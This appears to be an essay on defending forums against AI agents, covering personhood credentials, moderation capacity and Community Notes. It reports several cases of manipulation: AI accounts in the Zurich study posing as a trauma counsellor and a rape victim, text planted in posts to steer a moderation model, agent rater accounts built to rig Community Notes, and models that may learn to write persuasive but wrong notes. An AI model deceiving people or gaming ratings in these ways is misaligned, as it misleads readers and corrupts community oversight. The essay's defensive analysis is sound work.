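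1. The person enrols with an issuer, such as a government or a company, which checks that they are a person and haven't enrolled before.
2. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list that has one entry per person, and the secret key stays on the phone.
3. When a forum asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the forum that the phone holds the secret key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
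4. The phone also sends a tag that is specific to the forum.

The phone computes the tag with a hash function, H, the same kind of function that Hashcash used for email:

tag = H(secret, site)

The same secret and site always produce the same tag, but nobody can work out the secret from the tag. The proof also has to show that the phone used the right secret to compute the tag, because otherwise the user could make up a new tag for each account.

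Suppose Rob joins a repair forum and his phone sends the tag 4c91 (a real one would be much longer). He posts disguised advertisements for a heat pump company, and the moderators ban 4c91. Rob comes back with a new email address, a new laptop and a different internet connection. His phone still holds the same secret, so it computes 4c91 again and the forum blocks him without ever receiving his name.

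On a hi-fi forum, Rob's tag is e07b. The two forums can't match his accounts by comparing tags, even if the issuer helps them. This protects people who don't want their hobbies, illnesses and politics linked, but it also lets Rob start again on any forum that hasn't banned him.

Rob might return to the repair forum by telling the issuer that he has lost his phone, because a replacement credential with a new secret would produce a new tag. If the issuer refuses to replace lost credentials, it locks out honest people who lose their phones. Short expiry dates cause a similar problem. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but if each renewal creates a new secret, every ban ends when the credential expires.

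Rob could also enrol with a second issuer. Adler and colleagues would accept this, because they want several issuers so that no single one has too much power. A forum that recognised four issuers would give Rob at most four chances. That is annoying for moderators, but a spammer can otherwise open thousands of accounts.

A forum can also allow each person more than one account. For a limit of three, the phone could add a number from 1 to 3 to the calculation and produce three tags that nobody can link. Reddit could use the subreddit's name instead of the site's name, so someone could have one account for woodworking and another for a group about addiction. The more accounts a forum allows, the more times a banned person can come back.

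### Deciding who is a person

The cryptography works only if the issuer gives each person one credential. Issuers can try to ensure this in several ways, and Adler and colleagues don't recommend one over the others.

**Iris scans.** World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses a metal sphere called the Orb. As Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and World issues a World ID if the person is new. Iris recognition software turns the pattern of each iris into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has enrolled. If N people have enrolled and two different people's codes match by mistake with probability f, then a newcomer faces roughly this risk:

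chance of a wrong refusal ≈ N × f

With 18 million people enrolled, the system needs a false match rate (f) of about 1 in 18 billion per comparison to wrongly refuse only one newcomer in 1,000. With a billion enrolled and the same f, it would wrongly refuse about one in 18. The issuer can reduce these errors by requiring a closer match, but then more people will manage to enrol twice.

Users also have to trust the device. Adler and colleagues warn that it's hard to verify that specialised hardware has no hidden backdoor. Anyone who could make an Orb approve people who don't exist could create as many credentials as they liked. World has published the Orb's design, but a user can't easily tell whether the Orb in front of them follows it.

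**Government documents.** Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data that a phone can read. A credential issuer can record that a passport has been used without recording which credential its holder received. This uses checks that governments have already done, but a person with two nationalities may get two credentials, as may someone who renews a passport and gets a new number. Photo checks are much weaker, because AI can generate a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals sell real photos of people holding their passports.

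Digital wallets, phone apps that store official documents, could make personhood credentials easier to use. The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and EU law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer their residents a wallet. But an ordinary digital ID isn't enough, because it may show the forum a person's name or let the issuer see where the person uses it.

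**Vouching.** BrightID asks members to confirm that they know each other and analyses the resulting network. An operator can easily create 1,000 fake accounts that vouch for each other, but has trouble getting many real people to vouch for them, so the fake accounts form a cluster with few links to everyone else. This makes Douceur's attack on vouching harder but doesn't rule it out. A person may also get one credential through their colleagues and another through their choir if the two groups don't know each other. Vouching is better evidence that a person exists than that they have enrolled only once.

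The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", where people gather in many places at the same time. The organisers close the doors and give each person one token on the way out. Nobody can be in two places at once, so nobody has to show a document or have their eyes scanned. Each attendee has only one body, and the organisers check everyone simultaneously, which meets two of the conditions that Douceur thought unrealistic for computers. But dishonest organisers could hand out extra tokens or invent a whole meeting, so the meetings need witnesses from elsewhere.

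The systems differ greatly in size. The table's figure for World comes from a Ukrainian report on its layoffs, InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). The other figures come from Adler and colleagues.

| Method | How many people | Who can't easily join | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scans | Nearly 18 million with World by April 2026 | People who live far from an Orb or don't want a scan | The Orb's maker and whoever compares the codes |
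| Government documents | No overall count of credentials | About 850 million people without official ID | The government and whoever checks the document |
| Vouching | About 17,000 in 2022 with Proof of Humanity, which also uses vouching | People who don't know any members | The first members and the people they vouch for |
| Meetings at a set hour | Several thousand in 2022 with Idena, an online relative | People who are ill, working or caring for someone at that hour | The organisers and witnesses |

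Idena's members all solve picture puzzles online at the same time instead of meeting in person. This makes Idena easier to join than a pseudonym party, but current AI models can probably solve such puzzles too.

### World and its regulators

World's membership roughly tripled in less than two years, from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 to 18 million. That is under 2 percent of the billion people it originally planned to verify. Reddit alone has more than 500 million weekly users, according to *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (Hutchinson, 2026). Even if every World ID holder used Reddit, requiring a World ID would lock out over 96 percent of Reddit's weekly users.

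Regulators in several countries have made it harder for World to grow. Some objected to how it persuaded people to enrol. At launch, World introduced a cryptocurrency, WLD, and gave it to people who agreed to a scan. Torpey reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that World had obtained consent through this inducement and ordered the deletion of the biometric data it had collected there. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission called the tokens "undue influence" and ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, to stop.

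Other regulators objected to the data itself. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". In December 2024, the data protection authority in Bavaria, where World has its EU headquarters, found fundamental risks to a large number of people, according to Biometric Update's *World pauses German operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff*. NewsX's *Worldcoin faces EU crackdown* quotes the authority's president as saying that everyone who had given World their iris data would be able to have it erased.

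A right to erasure conflicts with a limit of one credential per person. If World deletes every trace of someone's iris, it can't recognise them when they return, so they can enrol again under a new secret. To address this, World splits each iris code into pieces that different computers hold and compare without putting them back together. The company told the Spanish data protection agency, AEPD (2026), that this lets it verify people without storing sensitive personal data. The legal dispute is partly over whether the pieces still count as personal data. Biometric Update reports in *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator* that World has asked for "a clear definition around anonymization". Splitting the codes reduces the harm if someone breaks into one of the computers, but the system as a whole can still recognise a person's eyes, as it must to enforce the limit.

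On 13 February 2026, days before World planned to reopen in Barcelona, Spain's data regulator warned that the company's iris scans could break EU data protection law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* stresses that this was a preventive warning, not a fine or a finding that World had broken the law. World postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

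Thailand and Colombia went further. In November 2025, Thailand ordered World to halt and to delete 1.2 million iris scans, according to Coinlive's *Thailand Orders Sam Altman's World Project to Halt*. World said it had complied with local law and that the order would hurt Thai users who relied on World for protection against scams. Colombia ordered World to close its operations there in October 2025 and rejected the companies' appeal on 18 June 2026, which made the closure final, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure*.

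World's position in late 2026 is mixed. Tools for Humanity announced layoffs in June, and Torpey puts World's token, WLD, about 95 percent below its peak. But World raised $52.5 million from a token sale in July, and in October it began selling a service that puts a "Human" badge on verified people in Zoom calls. Its app is now available in more than 150 countries, although people must visit an Orb for the strongest proof (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). World seems to have more success with employers, who can put an Orb in the office, than with individuals who have to find one.

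Apps that don't use the Orb can also face penalties over biometric data. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Yoti, a British company, withdrew its digital ID app from Spain after the Spanish agency fined it €950,000 over such data. Existing users could keep the app but would get no updates, and a court appeal could still bring it back. Someone whose forum accounts depended on one such app would have reason to worry about a similar withdrawal.

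### A verified person can still let an agent post

Even a credential that perfectly limits each person to one account doesn't show who writes the posts. A verified person can hand their account to an agent, and the account will keep its valid tag. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then has an AI run a scam from it. They argue that the scammer will do less harm with one profile than with hundreds, but say that a site that forbids agents will still need other ways to detect them.

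How much a one-account limit reduces harm depends on what the operator wants. The University of Zurich's AI accounts together averaged around 13 comments a day, so one verified account could have posted them all and stayed under a limit of 20 a day. But readers who looked at its history would have found one person claiming to be a trauma counsellor, a rape victim and much else. Limiting each person to one account would have made the lies easier to notice without reducing the number of comments.

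The limit helps more with votes. On a forum that enforces it, ten upvotes come from ten people's credentials, so one operator can't produce them alone. The votes still aren't independent if all ten people let agents built on the same model vote on their behalf.

An operator who needs more credentials can rent them. A person might lend out their phone's secret, or stay at home and approve each request as it comes in. Adler and colleagues expect such "authentication farms" wherever a site sets no limit on how many accounts a credential can verify, and compare them to CAPTCHA-solving services. Suppose a credential costs $10 a month to rent and an operator wants 1,000 verified accounts on a repair forum:

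| The forum's rule | Credentials the operator must rent | Cost for the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of accounts per credential | 1 | $10 |
| Three accounts per credential | 334 | $3,340 |
| One account per credential | 1,000 | $10,000 |

The price is invented, but the ratio between the first and last rows would be the same at any price. Without a limit per person, checking that users are human adds almost nothing to the cost of a large campaign, and the operator could use their own credential for free.

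With the limit, the rule works like a fee that honest newcomers don't have to pay. If moderators ban a rented account, the operator can't use that person's credential on the forum again and has to find someone else. This is an advantage over a fee, because an operator can always pay another $5, but only a limited number of people are willing to rent out their identity.

However, privacy protection lowers the operator's cost per account. Nobody can link tags across sites, so the same 1,000 credentials also work on 24 other repair forums. The operator then has 25,000 accounts for $10,000, or 40 cents each, and a ban on one forum doesn't affect the accounts on the others. The forums could prevent this by agreeing to compute tags as a single site, but then they could link their members' accounts across forums.

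A forum could make renting harder by repeating the check. World's Zoom service compares the photo from the Orb with a live selfie and the video feed, and by default one check lasts 24 hours. If people who rented out their credentials charged ten cents per selfie, daily checks would add about $3,000 a month to the cost of renting 1,000 accounts. But honest members would also have to take a selfie every day, and many would leave. It may make more sense to repeat the check only when an account suddenly changes its behaviour.

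None of this protects a small forum very well against a patient operator. Fifty accounts, enough to swing most votes there, would cost $500 a month at the same price.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could also use a credential to back an openly disclosed AI agent without giving their name, whereas signed delegation identifies the user. If the agent misbehaved and its user did nothing about it, the forum could bar that person from backing other agents for a while. Without the user's name, the forum couldn't sue them or even send them a complaint, but it could prevent them from returning the next day with a new agent.

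### What Reddit checks

Reddit plans to check only accounts that it suspects of being automated, and has said that such checks will be rare. According to Biometric Update, Reddit is considering passkeys, outside services such as World ID and, as a last resort, government ID. Reddit called government ID the least secure and least private of these methods, but said that countries such as the UK and Australia require it to use such checks.

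This approach spares ordinary users the check, but it can't catch an agent that Reddit's systems never suspected. Reddit failed to catch about 14 of the Zurich accounts, so even a perfect check would have missed them. A researcher could also have honestly passed the check on any of the Zurich accounts, since a person approved every comment.

A passkey is the easiest method for users, but it provides the least proof of personhood. It replaces a password with a secret key that the user's device creates for one account on one site. To log in, the user unlocks the key with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs a message that the site can verify. On an iPhone, Face ID compares the face in front of the camera with a record stored on the phone. The phone sends the site confirmation that the check succeeded, but not the face data.

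A forum therefore can't tell whether the same face has already unlocked other accounts. One person could create 1,000 passkeys for 1,000 accounts, each with a different key. With a personhood credential, by contrast, the same person always produces the same tag on the same site. Reddit says that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality" and show only that "a human probably did something". A passkey may not show even that, because some password managers store passkeys in software that an agent may be able to operate.

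Passkeys can still be useful against a careless operator. Someone who runs 200 agents and has to unlock a phone 200 times may decide it isn't worth the effort. But once the operator has done so, the agents can go on posting.

On 29 October 2026, Reddit announced a different change, which mainly affects readers. *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants the site to become a "primarily logged-in experience". Reddit will test this outside the United States in the coming months. Huffman said the front page might stay open and that people who arrive from a search or a shared link should still see what they came for, but he gave no details.

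He gave several reasons. Logged-in users get more relevant posts, and most programs that copy Reddit's content without permission don't log in. The change would also help Reddit sell targeted advertising. Search engines had been sending fewer visitors, and weekly referrals in October were down by more than a million on average.

A login requirement does not prove that a user is a person or has only one account, and agents that post on Reddit already have accounts. Requiring a login to read could make mass copying harder, because Reddit can limit or ban an account that reads thousands of threads an hour. But it could also keep out a homeowner who wants to read one old thread about a circuit breaker, making the forum's shared knowledge less public. When asked whether people looking for technical help would constantly run into a login screen, Huffman replied that Reddit would "have to test and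 find the right balance".

### Privacy and anonymity

Many people fear that any check will eventually connect what they write to who they are. Supporters of personhood credentials point to the cryptography, which prevents anyone from linking accounts through their tags but doesn't stop a site from recognising someone's browser, network address or writing style. Adler and colleagues also accept that people may speak less freely if they merely believe that someone can identify them. For example, someone may avoid asking about opioid withdrawal because they don't know how the cryptography protects them.

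Huffman's login plan met this kind of distrust. He said that Reddit doesn't need to know users' real identities but does need logins to target advertisements. When a user pointed out the apparent contradiction, he replied that Reddit knows people's interests but not their names. Those are different, but a long list of the subreddits someone reads can be more private than their name, and a required login would attach that list to an account. Huffman also promised a "truly private" browsing mode, though only in Reddit's app.

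A second objection concerns people who can't or won't enrol. Once some accounts have a mark showing that a person is behind them, readers may dismiss the rest as bots. A government that controls the issuer could deny credentials to its critics, which would make their posts look less believable. Several issuers would help, as long as forums accept them and the government can't control at least one of them. Credentials could also help some people whom current checks exclude, since about 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity they can use online.

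Bans that people can't get around also make moderators' mistakes more serious. Today, a user who was banned wrongly, or for breaking a rule by accident, can quietly open another account. A limit of one account per person would prevent this. Adler and colleagues think sites that enforce their rules this way must make them easy to find. A forum could also make most bans temporary and have a second moderator review the permanent ones.

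The strongest argument for credentials is that the likely alternative is worse. If agents overwhelm ordinary checks, sites and governments may demand passports, leaving somebody with a record that links each person's name to everything they post. Many of the people who make this argument have an interest in the outcome. Several of Adler's co-authors worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, and someone from Tools for Humanity contributed ideas, which the paper discloses. Torpey notes that one of Altman's companies makes convincing fakes easier to produce while another sells a way to prove you're a real person. The argument could still be right, but it doesn't show that people should give their iris scans to any particular company. A dishonest site could also trick users into uploading a passport to "renew" their credential, which a real credential would never require.

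A forum can avoid some of these problems by asking for a credential only where the number of people matters, which on a repair forum is mainly in voting. The forum could let anyone ask or answer a question but count only the votes of verified members. A homeowner whose heat pump has just failed could then post without first scanning an eye or finding a passport.

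## Moderators' work and human judgement of what agents post

A forum that gives each person one vote still needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and those people have limited time. Suppose a repair forum's volunteer moderators can spend ten hours a day on it between them. Checking a post takes three minutes, so they can check

10 × 60 / 3 = 200 posts a day

If 300 posts arrive each day, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a month it reaches 3,000 posts, and a new post waits 15 days for review. By then the homeowner has given up, and chatbots may already be repeating the answer. Three minutes per post is also optimistic. An expert who needs ten minutes to verify a technical answer can check only 60 in the same ten hours.

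To keep up, the forum could shorten each check to two minutes, find volunteers for another five hours a day, check only the posts that many people will see, or cut the number of posts to 200 through limits, fees or bans. Checking only popular posts saves a lot of work if most threads have few readers, but a chatbot may start citing an obscure one. The forum's traffic might not show this, because the chatbot's users don't have to visit the thread.

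### Readers as moderators

Slashdot, a technology news site, asked its readers to help check posts. In 2003 it had about a third of a million visitors a day, and a typical story got 257 comments. Each comment had a score from −1 to 5. The software regularly gave members with good karma five points to use within three days, and each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one. Other members then rated samples of these decisions as fair or unfair.

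Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot's logs, which covered 489,948 comments. Over 24,000 people moderated, typically seven times each, and paid staff made only 2.4 percent of the decisions. Members who reviewed the decisions agreed with 92 percent of them, but with only 77 percent of those that lowered a score. Reviewers could see the moderator's stated reason, such as "Insightful" or "Troll", which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, moderators and reviewers seem to have shared a rough idea of what a good comment was.

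Moderators were often too slow. Half of a typical story's comments arrived within three hours, but over 40 percent of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than three hours to do so. Mistakes also tended to go uncorrected. When at least two thirds of reviewers called a lowered score unfair, another moderator raised it again only 40 percent of the time.

How much attention a comment got depended heavily on when someone posted it:

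| Position in the discussion | Comments that anyone moderated | Typical wait for the first moderation |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 59% | 22 minutes |
| Middle | 25% | 79 minutes |
| Last fifth | 7% | 288 minutes |

The waiting times include only comments that someone eventually moderated, so Lampe and Resnick concluded that moderators were paying less attention to late comments, though these may also have been worse on average. An agent can take advantage of this by posting early, or by adding a recommendation to the end of a long thread, where hardly anyone will check it.

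Lampe and Resnick suggested highlighting each comment for moderators until enough of them had seen it, even if none of them changed its score. That would be useful on almost any forum. Slashdot's way of choosing moderators would be riskier today, because it relied largely on karma, which agents can now earn.

### What strict enforcement costs

A forum can also check posts faster by having strict rules and enforcing them with little discussion. This worked well for r/NoSleep, a Reddit community for horror stories where everyone must pretend the stories are true. On 7 May 2014, Reddit began automatically subscribing every new user to it. The community grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over two million in a year, according to a blog post by the Community Data Science Collective. It kept its customs, unlike Usenet during the influx of new users known as Eternal September.

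To find out why, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed 12 of its readers, writers and moderators for *Surviving an "Eternal September"*. The interviewees credited a well-organised team of moderators, who discussed their decisions in a private subreddit to enforce the rules consistently. Ordinary members helped by downvoting comments that broke the illusion until Reddit hid them. Software dealt with obvious violations, reminded people of the rules in the comment box and limited each writer to one story a day.

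Strict moderation also had drawbacks. Moderators removed even friendly comments such as "that was really great", because praising the writing implies that the story is fiction. After the newcomers arrived, the moderators tightened the rules on what counted as believable, and one established writer said he now contributed less. The interviews may understate this problem, since only one of the 12 interviewees had left the community. Kiene and Hill report in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"* that Lin and colleagues later reached similar conclusions about strong moderation and voting in a statistical study of other subreddits.

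Members of r/NoSleep could help moderate because anyone can see that a comment like "nice story" breaks the rule. On a repair forum, a wrong answer about a compressor looks much like a right one, so most members wouldn't know which answers to downvote.

Software helps Wikipedia check edits faster. ClueBot NG, one of its most active bots for removing vandalism, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as a natural experiment. While the bot was down, bad edits took almost twice as long to be undone. People and other tools undid fewer edits during the outages, but they eventually undid the rest.

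The bot therefore mainly saved time, and Wikipedia had enough volunteers to do the same work more slowly. A forum shouldn't count on people eventually cleaning up plausible AI-written answers in the same way. Vandalism is usually obvious to anyone who opens the page, even a year later, but spotting a wrong diagnosis takes the right knowledge.

Other research suggests that this kind of efficiency made it harder for Wikipedia to keep new editors. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) linked the fall in active editors since 2007 to stricter quality control and to software that helped editors reject contributions, both of which made newcomers less likely to stay. Wikipedia's written rules had also become hard to change, especially for newcomers. According to governancexborders' *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's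 editor decline* (2013), the share of newcomers who were desirable hadn't changed since 2006, so a drop in their quality doesn't explain the decline. The evidence is historical, so other causes may have contributed, but it makes sense that people don't often edit again after their first edit is removed within minutes.

Stricter checks can protect quality now but leave the forum with fewer people to check posts later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair forum starts automatically rejecting doubtful first posts, which saves its moderators an hour a day. It also drives away 12 good newcomers a month, three of whom would have become regulars and each spent ten minutes a day checking other people's answers. Every month, the forum loses another half an hour of daily help. After two months, the daily help lost equals the time saved, and from then on the forum is worse off. A forum overrun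 by agents may have to accept this loss, but it should count the newcomers who don't come back as well as the bad posts it stops.

Strict rules are also hard to relax. Kiene and colleagues warn that measures that prevent a short-term disaster may be wrong for a community once its growth slows. A forum that tightens its rules during a wave of agents could set a date to review them.

### Moderators facing AI-written posts

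AI-written posts make each check slower because moderators have to consider who wrote a post as well as whether it is any good. The 15 Reddit moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 worried about the quality of posts and how members would treat each other, and they had trouble enforcing their own rules. With no reliable detector, they used rules of thumb that took a lot of time and were often wrong. If looking into an account adds two minutes to a three-minute check, a moderator can check 120 posts in ten hours instead of 200.

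AskHistorians has an unusually clear standard for answers. Its moderators remove any that aren't in-depth and comprehensive, including jokes, bare links and short but correct answers. Gilbert explains that this gives experts time to write, since Reddit's voting favours whoever answers first. The moderators also remove Holocaust denial, because a lie takes less time to write than a good refutation. They extended this approach to AI-generated answers, which Gilbert thinks take space and attention away from experts.

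The rule used to be quick to enforce because most bad answers were short and a moderator could reject them at a glance. A moderator can't reject an agent's thousand-word answer on medieval taxation for being too short, and has to read all of it and check the sources. AskHistorians can still do this because some of its moderators are experts, but many forums have no expert moderators.

Removing quick answers also leaves people waiting. Someone curious about medieval taxes can wait until tomorrow, but someone without heating in January would rather have a short answer now. A repair forum could keep quick answers but hide their scores and show them in random order for the first few hours, so that an agent would gain less by being first.

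Gilbert calls moderators' work "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun", and points out that it contributes to the profits of commercial platforms. Volunteers who tire of the work can stop at any time, which would leave fewer people to moderate.

### Letting a model apply the rules

A language model can check a post in seconds, so having it enforce the rules could clear the whole backlog. Rules Hub, Reddit's optional tool for this, became public in August 2026. Moderators can set it to flag or remove posts. According to Horne, moderators still write the rules. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs that show why the software acted.

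Moderators from over 700 communities tested Rules Hub before its release. Reddit has made it available to new subreddits and planned a wider release for later in 2026, but said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Horne gives no error rates.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object that moderating involves more than applying written rules. Suppose a repair forum forbids advertising, and a member who works for a heat pump company recommends one of its parts to someone who asked. The moderators disagree about whether this is advertising, talk it over, and decide that such a recommendation is fine if the member says where they work. The wording of the rule hasn't changed, but its meaning is clearer, and several people know the reasons for it.

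If a model had removed the post, that discussion might never have happened. Neumann and colleagues argue that a community that stops applying its rules itself gradually loses the expertise to revise them. Its members may start wording rules so that a model will interpret them correctly, and moderators may keep the exact instructions secret so that people can't get around them. A member who wants to contest a decision then can't see the model's instructions, and the model can't take responsibility for the decision.

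They also doubt that a model will reliably follow the rules. The company that made the model has given it instructions that take priority over the forum's. A post can also include text meant to manipulate the model, an obvious tactic for an agent's operator. In the experiments comparing successive versions of GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues also gave models a very simple rule, to decline every challenge from a forum user. Four systems obeyed at least 99.9 percent of the time, but Claude obeyed 93.5 percent of the time and a small Llama model 94.2 percent. Those models were deciding whether to reply, so the figures may not apply to removing posts.

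Neumann and colleagues do not test their argument with an experiment, and human moderators are inconsistent too. Slashdot's reviewers disagreed with nearly a quarter of the decisions to lower a score. Testing rules on old posts and reading the logs should also catch many of a model's mistakes. But the concern about losing expertise applies even if the model makes no mistakes, because people learn what a rule means by arguing about difficult cases.

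Neumann and colleagues would let models assist people but not replace their decisions. A forum could have a model remove obvious spam and send doubtful posts to a person, along with a random sample of the posts it removed. Reviewing 20 sampled posts a day at three minutes each would take one of the team's ten hours. The reviews would show moderators where the model makes mistakes and keep them in practice.

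### Agents write, people decide

Community Notes is a system on X that adds short corrections to misleading posts. AI agents can write these notes, but only people can rate them, and the ratings determine which notes appear. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot with human writers. New contributors start by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and must earn the ability to write their own.

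Counting votes would let the larger political side decide every argument. The software instead uses a model that Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out like this:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- μ (mu) reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is higher for someone who likes most notes and lower for someone who is hard to please.
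- The rater factor describes a person's viewpoint, and the note factor describes which viewpoint the note appeals to. If both are positive or both are negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.
- The note intercept is whatever appeal the note has left, and serves as its helpfulness score.

The software works out the factors from past ratings, without labels for which side a rater is on. On X, the factors mostly line up with left and right in politics. The software uses them to explain as much of the ratings as it can, so the note factor accounts for most of the support that comes from only one side. The note intercept can be high only if people on both sides rate the note helpful.

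Suppose μ is 0.5, all rater intercepts are zero, and raters on the left have a factor of −1 while those on the right have a factor of +1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Raters on the right supply 90 percent of the ratings.

| | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | All raters who find it helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
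| Note A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Note B | 10% | 100% | 91% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Note B would narrowly win a simple vote, but the model gives it an intercept of only 0.05, well below note A's. With that intercept, its predicted rating is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 1 on the right and 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.1 on the left, which matches the ratings it got. The real software estimates all these numbers together and pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

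AI writers joined in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the system at SpaceXAI, explain how an agent earns the right to take part. It first writes notes that nobody sees, and software checks its latest 50 for working links, abuse and opinionated language. Once it has passed, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

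hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

Notes that few people have rated mostly don't count toward an agent's hit rate. An agent with a hit rate of 10 percent may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may publish 500. Human writers average about 1.4 percent by a similar calculation, so an agent has to do much better than that before it can publish on a large scale. Of the 65 AI accounts that started the test, 32 published a note for people to rate, and 19 of those were still active. A repair forum could set its agents' posting limits similarly.

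SpaceXAI's own AI writer is the largest. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that raters found helpful, but used only 22 percent of the ratings. It saves raters' time partly by withdrawing notes whose first ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. On 42 percent of the posts that got a helpful note, no person had proposed one, and on 30 percent no AI had. Raters still turned down most of the AI writer's notes, since only about one in ten of the posts it wrote on ended up displaying one.

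Miller and colleagues are evaluating their own product. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a separate AI writer from MIT for three months, although Li had earlier written with members of the X team. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher, after adjusting for differences between notes and raters. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

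A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public, 13 percent compared with 18 percent of human notes. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher helpfulness score. Critical raters were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary, often because the model had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

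A note that raters find helpful can still be inaccurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates AI note writers. Critical raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, which is reassuring if they could recognize errors. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to get high ratings could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, with sources that seem to support them.

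The system also has a backlog. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of appearing, so an agent that writes 500 notes a day needs about 5,000 ratings a day. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research which found that notes typically appeared after a post had received about 80 percent of its likes, replies and other engagement. Readers never saw a note on 91 percent of the posts for which one was proposed. AI writers can supply more notes sooner, but they don't increase the number of raters.

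In a newer type, the collaborative note, a model writes a draft, and raters can suggest changes as well as judge it. The model then revises the draft, and the process repeats until the note has a stable helpful rating or two weeks have passed, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Raters who know something the model doesn't can add it without writing a whole note.

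It's unclear whether people will stay interested in Community Notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* argues that a project meant to give users power has handed much of it to a few hobbyists and researchers. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that the number of people writing notes each month hovered between 30,000 and 40,000 in 2024 and then mostly fell in 2025. That decline began before the AI writers arrived, so they can't be its only cause. But if people who stop writing notes also stop rating them, the system will lose the judgement it depends on.

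### If the raters aren't people

This works only if the raters are real people. An operator who wants note B to score as high as note A needs left-wing support, and can get it from agent accounts that have spent a few months rating notes the way left-wing members do. If 20 real left-wing members have rated note B and two found it helpful, the operator needs 70 such accounts. If only two have rated it, both unfavourably, eight are enough. A simple vote would be easier to rig, because the accounts wouldn't need a history of left-wing ratings. But building that history takes an agent very little effort, and most notes don't get many ratings.

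Li and colleagues therefore want platforms to make it more likely that each rater is a separate person, limit any one account's influence, and look for accounts that rate together. Proof of personhood would help with the first, but verified people could still let agents do the rating. The two sides might then agree only because their agents run on the same few models.

A repair forum could borrow the design by holding back agents' answers until enough members have approved them. The forum would have to find out whether its members disagree in any consistent way. Professional technicians and amateurs might, and an answer that convinces both groups would then probably deserve more trust than one that convinces only amateurs. On many questions, though, the members may all know equally little, and their agreement is then no evidence of whether, for example, a crankcase heater has failed. If a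 homeowner has replaced the heater, one report from them would be worth more than ten ratings.
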